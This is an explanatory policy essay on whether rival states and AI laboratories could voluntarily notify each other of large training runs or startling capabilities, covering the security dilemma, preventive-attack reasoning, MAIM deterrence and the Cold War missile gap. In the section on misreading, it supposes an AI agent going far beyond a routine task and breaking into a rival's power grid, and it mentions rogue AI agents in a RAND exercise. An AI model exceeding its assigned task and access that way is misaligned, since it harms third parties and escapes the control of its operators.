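# Voluntary notification of ambiguous AI developments between rivals

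## What would a notification of an AI development be?

Voluntary notification means telling a rival about one's own activity, shortly before or after it happens, so that the rival does not misread it. Governments have long done this with missile tests and military exercises. In artificial intelligence, it would mean a company or state telling a competitor that it is about to train an unusually large model, or that a model has done something startling in a test.

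A laboratory might begin a training run several times larger than any before it. From outside, a rival government could see a half-empty data centre fill with chips and its power draw climb, while the laboratory says nothing. It could not tell from this whether the company has just received a large order of chips and wants a better coding assistant, or whether the company's government has asked for a system that can break into foreign networks and hopes to have it before anyone can respond. If the rival's officials assume the harmless explanation and are wrong, they will have lost months, so they have a reason to plan for the other one. The case for notification rests on the hope that a timely message would change what those officials do next.

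### The basic terms

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model's abilities from data. Software adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model, a little at a time, so that its output fits the data better. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take one chip that performs 10^15 operations a second about 3,000 years. A hundred thousand such chips would need just under twelve days at full speed, but several weeks in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

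FLOP measure the computation used to train a model. To learn what the model can do, developers run tests called capability evaluations. They may, for example, set it to break into a mock computer network or plan a biology experiment, and count how often it succeeds. The results can surprise the developers. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) observes that a model's capabilities are not obvious once training ends, and that new ones are often found only when testers look for them. This limits what an honest sender can put in a notice. Before a training run, the laboratory can state the run's size, dates and purpose, but it can only guess at what the model will be able to do. After the evaluations it can report the model's abilities, but by then the model exists and the rival may have been guessing for months.

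A large training run or a surprising result is an ambiguous development if it fits both a harmless and a threatening explanation. This depends on which explanations a rival can rule out, not on size alone. A modest run in a military laboratory may therefore worry rivals more than a huge run by a company with a well-known product schedule.

### Four messages that do a different job

Incident warnings are the easiest to mistake for notification, since the same officials might well handle both. In an incident warning, one government tells another that something has gone wrong and may already have crossed the border. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. The training run in the example above worries the rival because it may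 be going to plan, and it would never trigger an incident warning because nothing has gone wrong.

A product launch also informs the rival, but the company writes the announcement for customers and investors and has a commercial reason to make the model sound powerful. The launch also comes late, if it comes at all, because developers can use a model internally for some time without releasing it. During this internal deployment, an outsider who relies on launches does not know about the model.

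A developer's report to its own regulator may contain the facts a rival would most like to have, such as the size of the training run, the test results and the security around the model. But the developer files that report to meet a legal duty, and the regulator may well keep it confidential. The rival is then not reassured, because it learns only that the other government knows more than it does.

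A state that signs a treaty owes the other side whatever declarations the text requires, on the dates it sets. A missing declaration is a breach, and some treaties let inspectors check. A state that notifies voluntarily chooses when to notify and can stop at will. Russia stopped in 2023, when it announced that it would no longer share information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European transparency agreement (*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, War on the Rocks, 2026). Because the sender is free to stay silent even while the practice lasts, a receiver that gets no notice cannot tell whether there is no large training run or one that the sender prefers not to mention.

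### Who would tell whom

Unlike missile forces, which belong to governments, most of the leading AI models belong to companies, as Shoker and colleagues stress. The people who know about a development are therefore often not the ones who conduct diplomacy.

Companies could notify each other. Their researchers often know one another, and Shoker and colleagues suggest that some exchange of information about incidents could be as simple as an informal meeting between laboratories. But a competing company does not control an air force or an intelligence service, so a notice between companies lowers the risk of sabotage or attack only if the receiving company passes it on to its government and the government believes it.

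A company can also report a development to its own government. This doesn't notify a rival, but a government can only pass on what it knows. For serious incidents, Triolo argues that Washington and Beijing would each first need a domestic system that obliges major AI companies to report them, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Domestic reporting is needed even more for training runs, because a run in a domestic data centre can finish without any foreigner learning its purpose, while a foreign hospital will probably find out eventually if an AI agent breaks into its systems.

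A notification from one government to the other reaches the people who decide whether to race, sabotage or attack. This route is also the slowest, and the receiver has an extra reason to doubt the notification, because the sending government may leave out secret programmes of its own. In principle a company could write directly to the rival's government, but it seems very unlikely to do so without its own government's consent.

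### The security dilemma

In what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, or seem to, so a harmless act can provoke a hostile response. Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" gives the classic account. Suppose country A fears foreign hackers and trains a model to find the holes in its own software. The same model can find the holes in country B's software. B cannot see A's intentions, so it plans for what the model could do and starts a larger training run to protect itself. Because A knows its own run was defensive, it sees no innocent reason for B's and concludes that B was hostile all along. Both countries end up worse off, though each only wanted to be safe.

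Jervis argued that the security dilemma is most severe when attackers have the advantage and when outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. As the example shows, the two are hard to tell apart in AI. An article in Lawfare, a journal of national security law, adds that lying is easier when a technology gives little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

Notification affects one link in this chain, B's guess about A's purpose. It doesn't change what A's model can do. If A really is seeking dominance, B has guessed correctly, and a candid notice would confirm its fears. How much one expects of notification therefore depends a good deal on what one thinks drives the rivalry. The Atlantic Council's *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021) disputes the common view that the main danger comes from "revisionist" states, which set out to challenge the existing order,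 and criticizes the United States for putting too much into military build-up and too little into measures that build confidence. Someone who holds the common view will think that a message about intentions addresses the wrong problem.

### From the hotline to foundation models

Notification is a confidence-building measure. Such measures, which usually stop short of treaty limits, make a state's conduct easier for others to interpret correctly. The concept developed after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, through the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 and a 1972 agreement on naval incidents, and was formalized at the Helsinki conference of 1975. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, uses Marie-France Desjardins's scheme, which divides these measures into four groups: sharing information, admitting inspectors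 and observers, setting rules of the road for military operations, and limiting the readiness of forces. Notification belongs to the first group. It is less demanding than the other kinds of measure because the sender gives up no weapons and lets nobody in.

The first proposals for AI concerned military uses. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) argued that the Cold War measures offered one model for managing the risks of military AI. Horowitz and Scharre then listed possible measures as preliminary ideas for discussion, not outright recommendations. These included public commitments to test military AI properly, markings that show how autonomous a vehicle is, areas closed to autonomous systems, and strict human control over nuclear launch.

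The item closest to notification was an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. Under it, militaries might tell each other in advance about planned deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas and consult when questions came up. This is full advance notice, but it covers the movements of drones, not AI development. It would also be easier to check than notice of a training run, because other navies can watch how a drone ship behaves and compare that with the rules, even though they cannot inspect its code.

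Horowitz and Scharre thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown and military spending on AI was still modest, but they did see a security dilemma, mainly in testing. A military that expects its rival to field a new system first will be tempted to cut its own tests short, and this fear can be self-fulfilling. They also acknowledged that a state that explains how it tests its systems may help an adversary build better ones, so it has to decide whether it prefers a rival with reliable AI or one with accident-prone AI. Notices about training runs raise a similar worry, because a competitor that learns the size of a run also learns what it would have to match.

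In 2021, Horowitz and Kahn argued to the new Biden administration that it could foster cooperation on military AI and still pursue American military leadership. Their longer article that year in *The Washington Quarterly* made a useful distinction, taken up by later writers, between accidents, inadvertent escalation and unintentional conflict. As Shoker and colleagues summarise it, an accident happens when a system malfunctions, and inadvertent escalation happens when people use a system inappropriately and make a tense situation worse. Unintentional conflict can arise when uncertainty about how algorithms behave makes it harder for states to signal to each other, and they end up fighting although neither meant to. Notification is mainly a remedy for this last problem.

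By 2023 attention had moved from weapons to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California brought together people from AI companies, universities, government and civil society, and Shoker and colleagues wrote up the results. The participants held that either laboratories or governments could carry out the measures, so laboratories could now send notifications too.

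Incident sharing comes closest to notification of a capability. The participants did not settle what counts as an "incident", but one category they considered was a new and dangerous capability, such as the ability to manipulate users or design a synthetic biochemical agent. Under that definition, a laboratory would share a startling test result even if nobody had been harmed. The participants also left open why anyone would share incidents and how others could be sure the reports were accurate.

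System cards are documents in which a developer sets out a model's intended uses, limits and test results, and a rival can read one without access to the model. They have some of the faults of a product launch, though, since today's cards mostly accompany a release and address the whole world. Shoker and colleagues add that outsiders struggle to check them, and that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their models can do. A more modest suggestion in the same proceedings may be more useful here. A state could publish which capabilities would require extra approval before anyone develops or uses them. Rivals would then know in advance what that state regards as alarming, which would make a later notice easier to interpret.

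The other measures are less like notification. A hotline is a channel for sending a notice, and it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary. Joint red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous behaviour, would reveal more than a notice and require far more trust. Shared evaluations would give both sides the same way to measure models but would not disclose anyone's results. Table-top exercises rehearse a crisis, and watermarks address the separate problem of recognising AI-generated content. None of the measures covers a training run before the model exists.

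That gap probably exists because notification would require states to disclose information they would rather keep private. Shoker and colleagues note that states are reluctant to enter agreements that demand much transparency about their capabilities. They were hopeful because research into a model's safety is largely separate from research into its performance, so rivals can share the first and keep the second to themselves. But a notification would disclose the size of a training run or the result of a capability evaluation, which are facts about performance.

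Three years later, public accounts of diplomacy between the United States and China up to December 2026 still described no arrangement for either side to tell the other about training runs or new capabilities. The two governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, though according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* it appeared in no written statement. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the closest thing to notification, Bessent's expectation earlier that month that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Beijing would then learn how American laboratories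 test their models, but not what the tests found. Coverage of these summits might not mention a private understanding between companies or an arrangement between another pair of rivals.

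## How could a rival misread AI progress, and what might it do?

Officials who see chips being installed in a foreign data centre have to judge what it is for, and they can be wrong in more than one way. They might respond mildly, by spending more on their own programme, or they might steal the rival's work, sabotage its computers or bomb them. Sabotage and bombing are preventive when they aim to stop a rival from gaining an advantage later, rather than to answer an attack that has already begun.

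### Three false alarms and a miss

The easiest mistake is probably to take a commercial training run for a bid for dominance. The rival sees chips arriving and power use climbing, which would also happen if the company only wanted a better product to sell. But the company may also hold defence contracts, and politicians in its country may talk about winning an AI race, so the rival's analysts infer that the state is behind the run and wants a lead that nobody can close. The rival will most likely respond by speeding up its own programme.

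The rival may also try to steal the model. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes that the leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers. Theft could correct the rival's mistake, since testing the stolen model may reveal that it is only a coding assistant. But if the company detects the theft, its own government would have to interpret a hostile act.

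A test result can also mislead. Suppose a laboratory reports that its new model broke into most of the mock networks its testers had built. A foreign intelligence service may infer that the model could break into its country's defence ministry tomorrow. But a mock network may have no one defending it and may contain flaws that the testers planted. It would take much more work to produce a usable weapon, which has to reach particular systems, stay hidden inside them and do its damage at a chosen moment. Yet the service can't just discount the result, because a test can also understate a model's ability if the testers were poor at elicitation, the work of finding the prompts, tools and further training that bring out everything a model can do.

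Officials have also heard warnings that make the alarming interpretation seem natural. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to the defence establishment, testified to a Senate committee in March 2025 about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. The Washington Times (2025) reported him saying that AGI might bring a large first-mover advantage through the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon". A government that believes a rival has such a weapon has more reason to sabotage or strike than one that has only seen a large data centre. Brundage thinks that if the supposed weapon threatens the government's nuclear forces, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even on incomplete information.

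A rival could mistake an accident caused by an AI agent for a deliberate attack. For example, a company might give an agent a routine task, and the agent might go far beyond it and break into the rival's power network. If the rival traces the intruder to a model made in the other country, it may infer that the other government ordered the attack, or was at least trying out a weapon, and may retaliate in kind. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, one group played the US president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One key need that emerged was to work out who or what was responsible. The planned US–China incident channel addresses this mistake more directly than any notice about a training run could.

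A rival can also miss a real leap. If a laboratory finds a much more efficient way to train models and keeps the resulting model internal, outsiders see the same data centre drawing the same power. The rival infers that nothing has changed and doesn't respond. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could make this mistake. More influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

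Doing nothing is safe for a while, but a government that discovers a rival's leap in AI late has fewer options and less time to consider them. Fear of such a surprise gives governments a reason to react to weaker signs, so an intelligence service that tries harder to catch every leap will raise more false alarms.

### When does preventive action look worthwhile?

A simple rule shows how a mistaken belief can lead to an attack. Let p be the probability that the other side is about to gain a decisive lead, s the chance that preventive action works, L the loss if nothing is done and the lead is real, and K the cost of acting, including any retaliation. A government that does nothing expects to lose p × L. A government that acts pays K for certain, and it still suffers L if the threat was real and the action fails, so it expects to lose K + p × (1 − s) × L. Acting is the better choice when the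 second total is smaller than the first, which reduces to:

p × s × L > K

Suppose, for illustration, that L is 100, s is 0.5 and K is 10. The government then gains from attacking when p × 50 is more than 10, so when p is above 0.20. At p = 0.15, an attack would avert an expected loss of 7.5, which is less than K, and the government holds back. At p = 0.30, it would avert an expected loss of 15, which is more than K, and the government attacks. The other side's training run may be the same harmless one in both cases.

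The threshold is well below one half, so a government can attack even when it thinks the project probably poses no such threat. At p = 0.25, for example, it should still attack by this rule. A small error by an analyst can therefore cause an attack, since moving the estimate from 15% to 25% is enough.

The mistakes affect different parts of the rule. A misread commercial run raises p. A misread test result raises both p and L, because the imagined weapon makes it worse to be behind. An agent's accident can lower K, since leaders who think a conflict has already started will expect less additional harm from another attack. Delaney similarly argues that Chinese attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out in Taiwan. A missed leap leaves p too low. An honest message about the project would mainly change p.

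The rule is crude because it treats a government as a single rational decision-maker, allows only a choice between acting now and never acting, and depends on p, s and L, which nobody can measure. It is still useful for locating disagreements, because most people who argue about preventive attacks on AI projects disagree about one of these four quantities.

### The RAND study of preventive attack

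Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states into war. RAND published a version of the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The study is a work of political theory. They assume that rapid AI progress continues, set out the variables that create pressure to attack, and apply them to three scenarios.

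Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, quotes the study's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. How well the measures would work corresponds to s, and their cost to K. The expected shift bears on both p and L.

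L also includes the inevitability of conflict. Falling behind is a disaster only if the stronger side will use its strength, either to wage war or to make demands the weaker side cannot refuse. Nobody expects Britain to bomb American data centres, even though an American breakthrough would leave Britain at least as far behind as it would leave China.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is higher still if leaders also expect the change to come fast and the first mover to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has less reason to attack because it can expect to catch up. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

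More surprisingly, they find that a state seems more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. Under the rule, a possible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows from experience what a rival would gain, so its L is less speculative, and it may have better means of attack, so its s is higher. If this is right, the country that is catching up may have the most to fear from being misread.

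Even so, attacks to prevent a monopoly have entered the American debate. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that if a surprise breakthrough puts China first, or nearly first, the US government should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China has AGI. A Chinese laboratory that made such a breakthrough would then have a good reason to keep quiet about it.

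A determined enemy can attack data centres. Iran did so in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, when it bombed Amazon sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The bombings are evidence that such attacks can succeed, which is relevant to s, but they are weak evidence of how a government would behave if it feared a rival's AGI.

Each variable in the study matters through what leaders believe about it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on an exercise in which participants had to recommend an American response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. Participants in an exercise risk nothing, so this is modest evidence about how a real cabinet would act. But it suggests that belief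 in a first-mover advantage makes leaders both readier to attack and readier to skip the procedures in which someone might notice a mistake.

Clark infers from the study that explaining to politicians how powerful AI could become may make them more willing to attack. Keeping them uninformed is hardly a good alternative, though. The study recommends making an attack less likely to succeed by spreading computing over many hardened sites with spare capacity. This lowers s, and in the example above, a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the threshold from 0.20 to 0.50. But a rival will find it harder to see what is happening at scattered, hardened sites, so its estimate of p may become less accurate.

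### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists would rather organise the threat of preventive action than remove it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepares training data.

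Hendrycks and colleagues start from the position of the country that is behind. A rival that builds a superintelligence can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and puts everyone in danger if it doesn't. The other powers will therefore disable the project rather than wait to see which happens. Each power knows this about the others, so none dares to seek a monopoly. The argument is partly a prediction and partly advice, since Hendrycks and colleagues think that the great powers are already in this position and should try to make it stable.

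States would escalate gradually, starting with spying and then covertly interfering to spoil a training run. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks, and finally to strikes on data centres or power stations. All of this requires a state to spot a dangerous project in time and distinguish it from a harmless one.

Critics focus on that requirement. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that it would be very hard to know when a rival's project had reached the critical point. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia and would easily misperceive what it saw. Mazarr made the point again in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describing the result as "locking in a mutual threat to start a war over ambiguous conditions". In terms of the rule, MAIM commits governments to act once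 p is high enough, but they have no agreed way to estimate p.

Mazarr also argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In his view, the threat also gives a state a reason to hurry, since a state that finished its superintelligence before the attack could use it to prevent the attack. He also thinks the analogy to mutual assured destruction is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

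Hendrycks and colleagues foresaw part of the problem. They want the powers to spell out the steps of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistakes the sabotage of a training run for the start of a general war. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would let a rival leave ordinary commercial data centres alone.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered the critics. Delaney's review, which draws on both the criticism and their answer, gives two replies to the complaint that there is no clear line. The first is that vague threats can deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it behaves more carefully than it would if NATO countries never shot drones down. The second is that a state can show where its line is by escalating slowly, using cyberattacks and minor sabotage long before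 missiles, which leaves time to negotiate.

Neither reply seems to settle the matter. Radar shows both sides where a drone is, so the only doubt is about the response, but with a training run the facts are also in doubt. Slow escalation has a different weakness, because its mildest steps are also the secret ones. If someone quietly corrupts a training run, the engineers may blame a bug and miss the warning, or they may suspect the wrong country.

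Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works roughly as described, and about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show that even a fairly sympathetic reader of MAIM has to accept a large risk of escalation.

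A formal model gives some support for expecting sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that if the United States and China play the game only once, the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. When he adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals, cooperation to stop the technology from spreading becomes possible. A single round also gives neither side a chance to earn the reputation for telling the truth that voluntary notification would depend on.

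Critics of MAIM want data centres hidden, scattered and hardened so that an attack would fail. Delaney points out that supporters should instead want them in remote places where sabotage would kill fewer people, with security loose enough for rivals to see what is going on inside.

### Would a lead be decisive?

Preventive action makes sense only if L is very large, and several specialists doubt it would be. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy or disable practically all its weapons at the first attempt, without having tested the plan under real conditions. The defender could meanwhile use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and add new ways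 to deliver warheads. Delaney thinks that even quite exotic attacks could leave dozens of working warheads. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* applies the same reasoning to American policy and concludes that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, given the US nuclear deterrent.

Nuclear weapons reduce L, because a country with a secure arsenal cannot be conquered however far behind it falls. They also raise K, because the target of a preventive strike can retaliate with them. If L falls from 100 to 40 and K rises from 10 to 20, with s still at 0.5, the threshold becomes 1.0, and no degree of alarm would justify a strike.

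If covert sabotage has a downside of only 2 and a 0.2 chance of working, the threshold is 0.25 even with the smaller loss. All these figures are invented too, but they suggest that a government that trusts its nuclear deterrent would still have reason to sabotage a project it had misread. States also already hack each other, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would break with established practice.

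Mazarr doubts that a decisive lead would arrive suddenly enough to cause panic. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with some fields far ahead of others. Even a brilliant scientific idea needs experiments to confirm it and factories to turn it into goods, which can take years. If he is right, a worried government has time to wait and reassess.

The value of waiting depends on how fast the chance of successful action shrinks, so gradual progress calms a rival only if it leaves time to act later. With the original numbers and p at 0.30, acting at once has an expected gain of 15 − 10 = 5. Suppose the government could learn the truth by waiting three months, but s, the chance of success, would fall to 0.3. It would then act only if the threat were real, for an expected gain of 0.30 × (30 − 10) = 6, so waiting is better. If s fell to 0.2 instead, the expected gain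 from waiting would be only 3, and the government would do better to attack at once, despite the poor evidence.

People who expect faster change argue that once AI systems can do AI research, a small lead could grow quickly because each system helps to build a better one. Delaney thinks this would probably take months or years, long enough for China to notice. Brundage warns that the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, as it regularly does among companies. He adds that the Cold War became fairly stable only after the two sides had spent a long time developing strategic ideas, investing in diplomacy and agreeing on confidence-building measures.

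In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, assumes a longer timescale, with full AGI 15 to 30 years away. She argues that the years before it arrives are the most dangerous because nobody can tell how far anyone else has got. She compares them to the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes developing AGI faster but more openly to shorten the uncertain period.

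Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Cutting corners also makes accidents by AI agents more likely, and a rival could misread those too. Kreps's remedy depends at least as much on openness as on speed. She assumes that rival governments can see test results, the scale of training or similar signs of progress. A fast race in secret would give them less time to correct their mistakes.

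Even if the sceptics are right about the technology, they could be underestimating the danger. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that fears a disarming first strike could attack to prevent it, even if no rival is able to carry one out.

Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality, but he finds little sign of such fears so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He concedes that a single, obvious threshold could change this. In the nearer term, he expects criminals or terrorists to misuse AI, and models to cause unintended harm. Governments would then have to ask whether anyone had ordered the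 attack, as the participants in RAND's cyberattack exercise did.

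## Why is AI capability harder to observe than physical arms?

Around 1960, American intelligence agencies badly overestimated the Soviet Union's arsenal of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States. The imagined Soviet lead became known as the missile gap, and the agencies corrected their mistake within two years by counting the missiles. A government could misjudge a rival's AI programme just as badly, but the mistake would be harder to correct because there would be far less to count.

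### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that the missiles were in mass production. He was bluffing, but American analysts had little evidence to counter the claim. As Bird and Bird recount in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history, foreigners could not travel in most of the country, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no spy with access to the missile programme.

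The National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, completed in February 1960, forecast 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. After reviewing the evidence again, US intelligence agencies admitted in that August's estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that they could not positively identify any operational launch site except the known test range. They reasoned instead from Soviet strategy, factory practice and the number of missiles a Soviet planner would need to destroy American bomber bases. They did not trust that last calculation because its result varied so much with the assumptions.

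The agencies disagreed, so they set out three possible Soviet programmes. Air Force intelligence thought the largest most likely, the Army and Navy favoured the smallest, and the director of the CIA chose the one in between. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a May 1961 memorandum, gives the numbers these views implied for mid-1961. In September 1961, the agencies cut the total to between 10 and 25 in the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

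| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | 50, 150 or 200 | 200, 400 or 700 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

Most of the new evidence came from satellites. The first fully successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. By September 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They knew what to look for because deployed launch sites closely resembled those at the test range. Many of the places they had suspected turned out to have no missiles. A human source, the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovskiy, had also reported in the spring of 1961 that very few ICBMs were operational.

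Bird and Bird point out that the main difficulty was ruling out a large hidden force. One good photograph was enough to find a launcher, but to show that there was no such force, the agencies needed photographs of every place where it could be. Army intelligence had argued in August 1960 that the failure to find launch sites was evidence of a small force. The argument was sound, but it persuaded few people until the agencies had photographed enough territory. Even then, the head of Air Force intelligence insisted that there were about 50 launchers.

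Missile launchers were useful to count. Each was large and stayed in place because it came with guidance equipment, fuel stores and housing. A site seems to have taken more than a year and a half to prepare, so satellites had many chances to photograph it before it could fire. The number of launchers was also close to the number of missiles that could arrive in a first salvo, which was what American planners feared. Photographs of the shorter-range missile sites did not show which type of missile each one used, but the launcher count could not have been off by a factor of ten.

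### What could outsiders count in AI?

The data centre is probably the nearest equivalent to a launch site. It is large, takes many months to build and needs a lot of electricity, so outsiders can photograph the building and its cooling equipment and follow the power lines. They can often learn roughly how many chips a company has bought, because suppliers report their sales and exporters need licences. Job advertisements show what kinds of engineers a laboratory wants. Research papers show some of its methods, and anyone can test a model once the developer has released it.

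An analyst can use a data centre's power draw to estimate the most computation a laboratory could use for training there in a given period. Suppose a new data centre draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The building then holds about 70,000 chips. If each performs 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time, they can complete about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. All these inputs are assumptions, but an analyst could find reasonable values for them.

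A laboratory's chips and power supply set only an upper limit on the size of the model it could be training, which tells a rival much less than a count of missile launchers would. The laboratory might use the chips for one huge training run, for hundreds of small experiments or for answering customers' questions, and its power use would look much the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, drew on media reports in its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* and found that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or to serving users. An outsider who assumed that all of OpenAI's chips were training one model would have overestimated that model's size several times over.

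*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article in AI Frontiers, an online magazine of AI commentary, argues that chips, computation and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, and that new algorithms, new model designs and better ways of learning from data may matter just as much. Better algorithms do not show up in satellite photographs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and had apparently cost much less to develop. The company attributed much of this to its algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many American developers, even though DeepSeek was one of the more open laboratories in China and had been publishing its models and methods for more than a year.

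Outsiders also find it hard to see what happens after the main training run. Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text, and then move on to post-training, in which it practises particular skills such as solving mathematical problems or writing code. Post-training can greatly change a model's abilities without a new building or chip order. Extra computation when the model runs can do the same, because many current models work through a problem at length before they answer and often do better with more time. A developer can therefore get better answers from an existing model by moving chips from serving customers to working on its own questions.

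Internal deployment also hides the finished model. The leading models spend months inside their companies before release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which it did not plan to release for months. The delay may grow, because a company whose model speeds up AI research has good reason not to sell it to competitors.

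A model's purpose is even harder to observe because, unlike an ICBM, a model can do many jobs, and its owners may not yet have decided which they want most.

### Computation is a poor measure of ability

Outsiders can estimate how much computation a model used, so they sometimes treat it as a measure of what the model can do. Some laws use compute thresholds for much the same reason. This worked fairly well for several years. Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before and was plainly better. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern.

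In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less computation to train than its immediate predecessor, although it did better on many useful tasks. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to make post-training far more productive, by training models to reason through problems.

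Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Under the old methods, a developer might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new ones, it could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, so a rival that judged models by their training computation would think the second model about a ninth as good.

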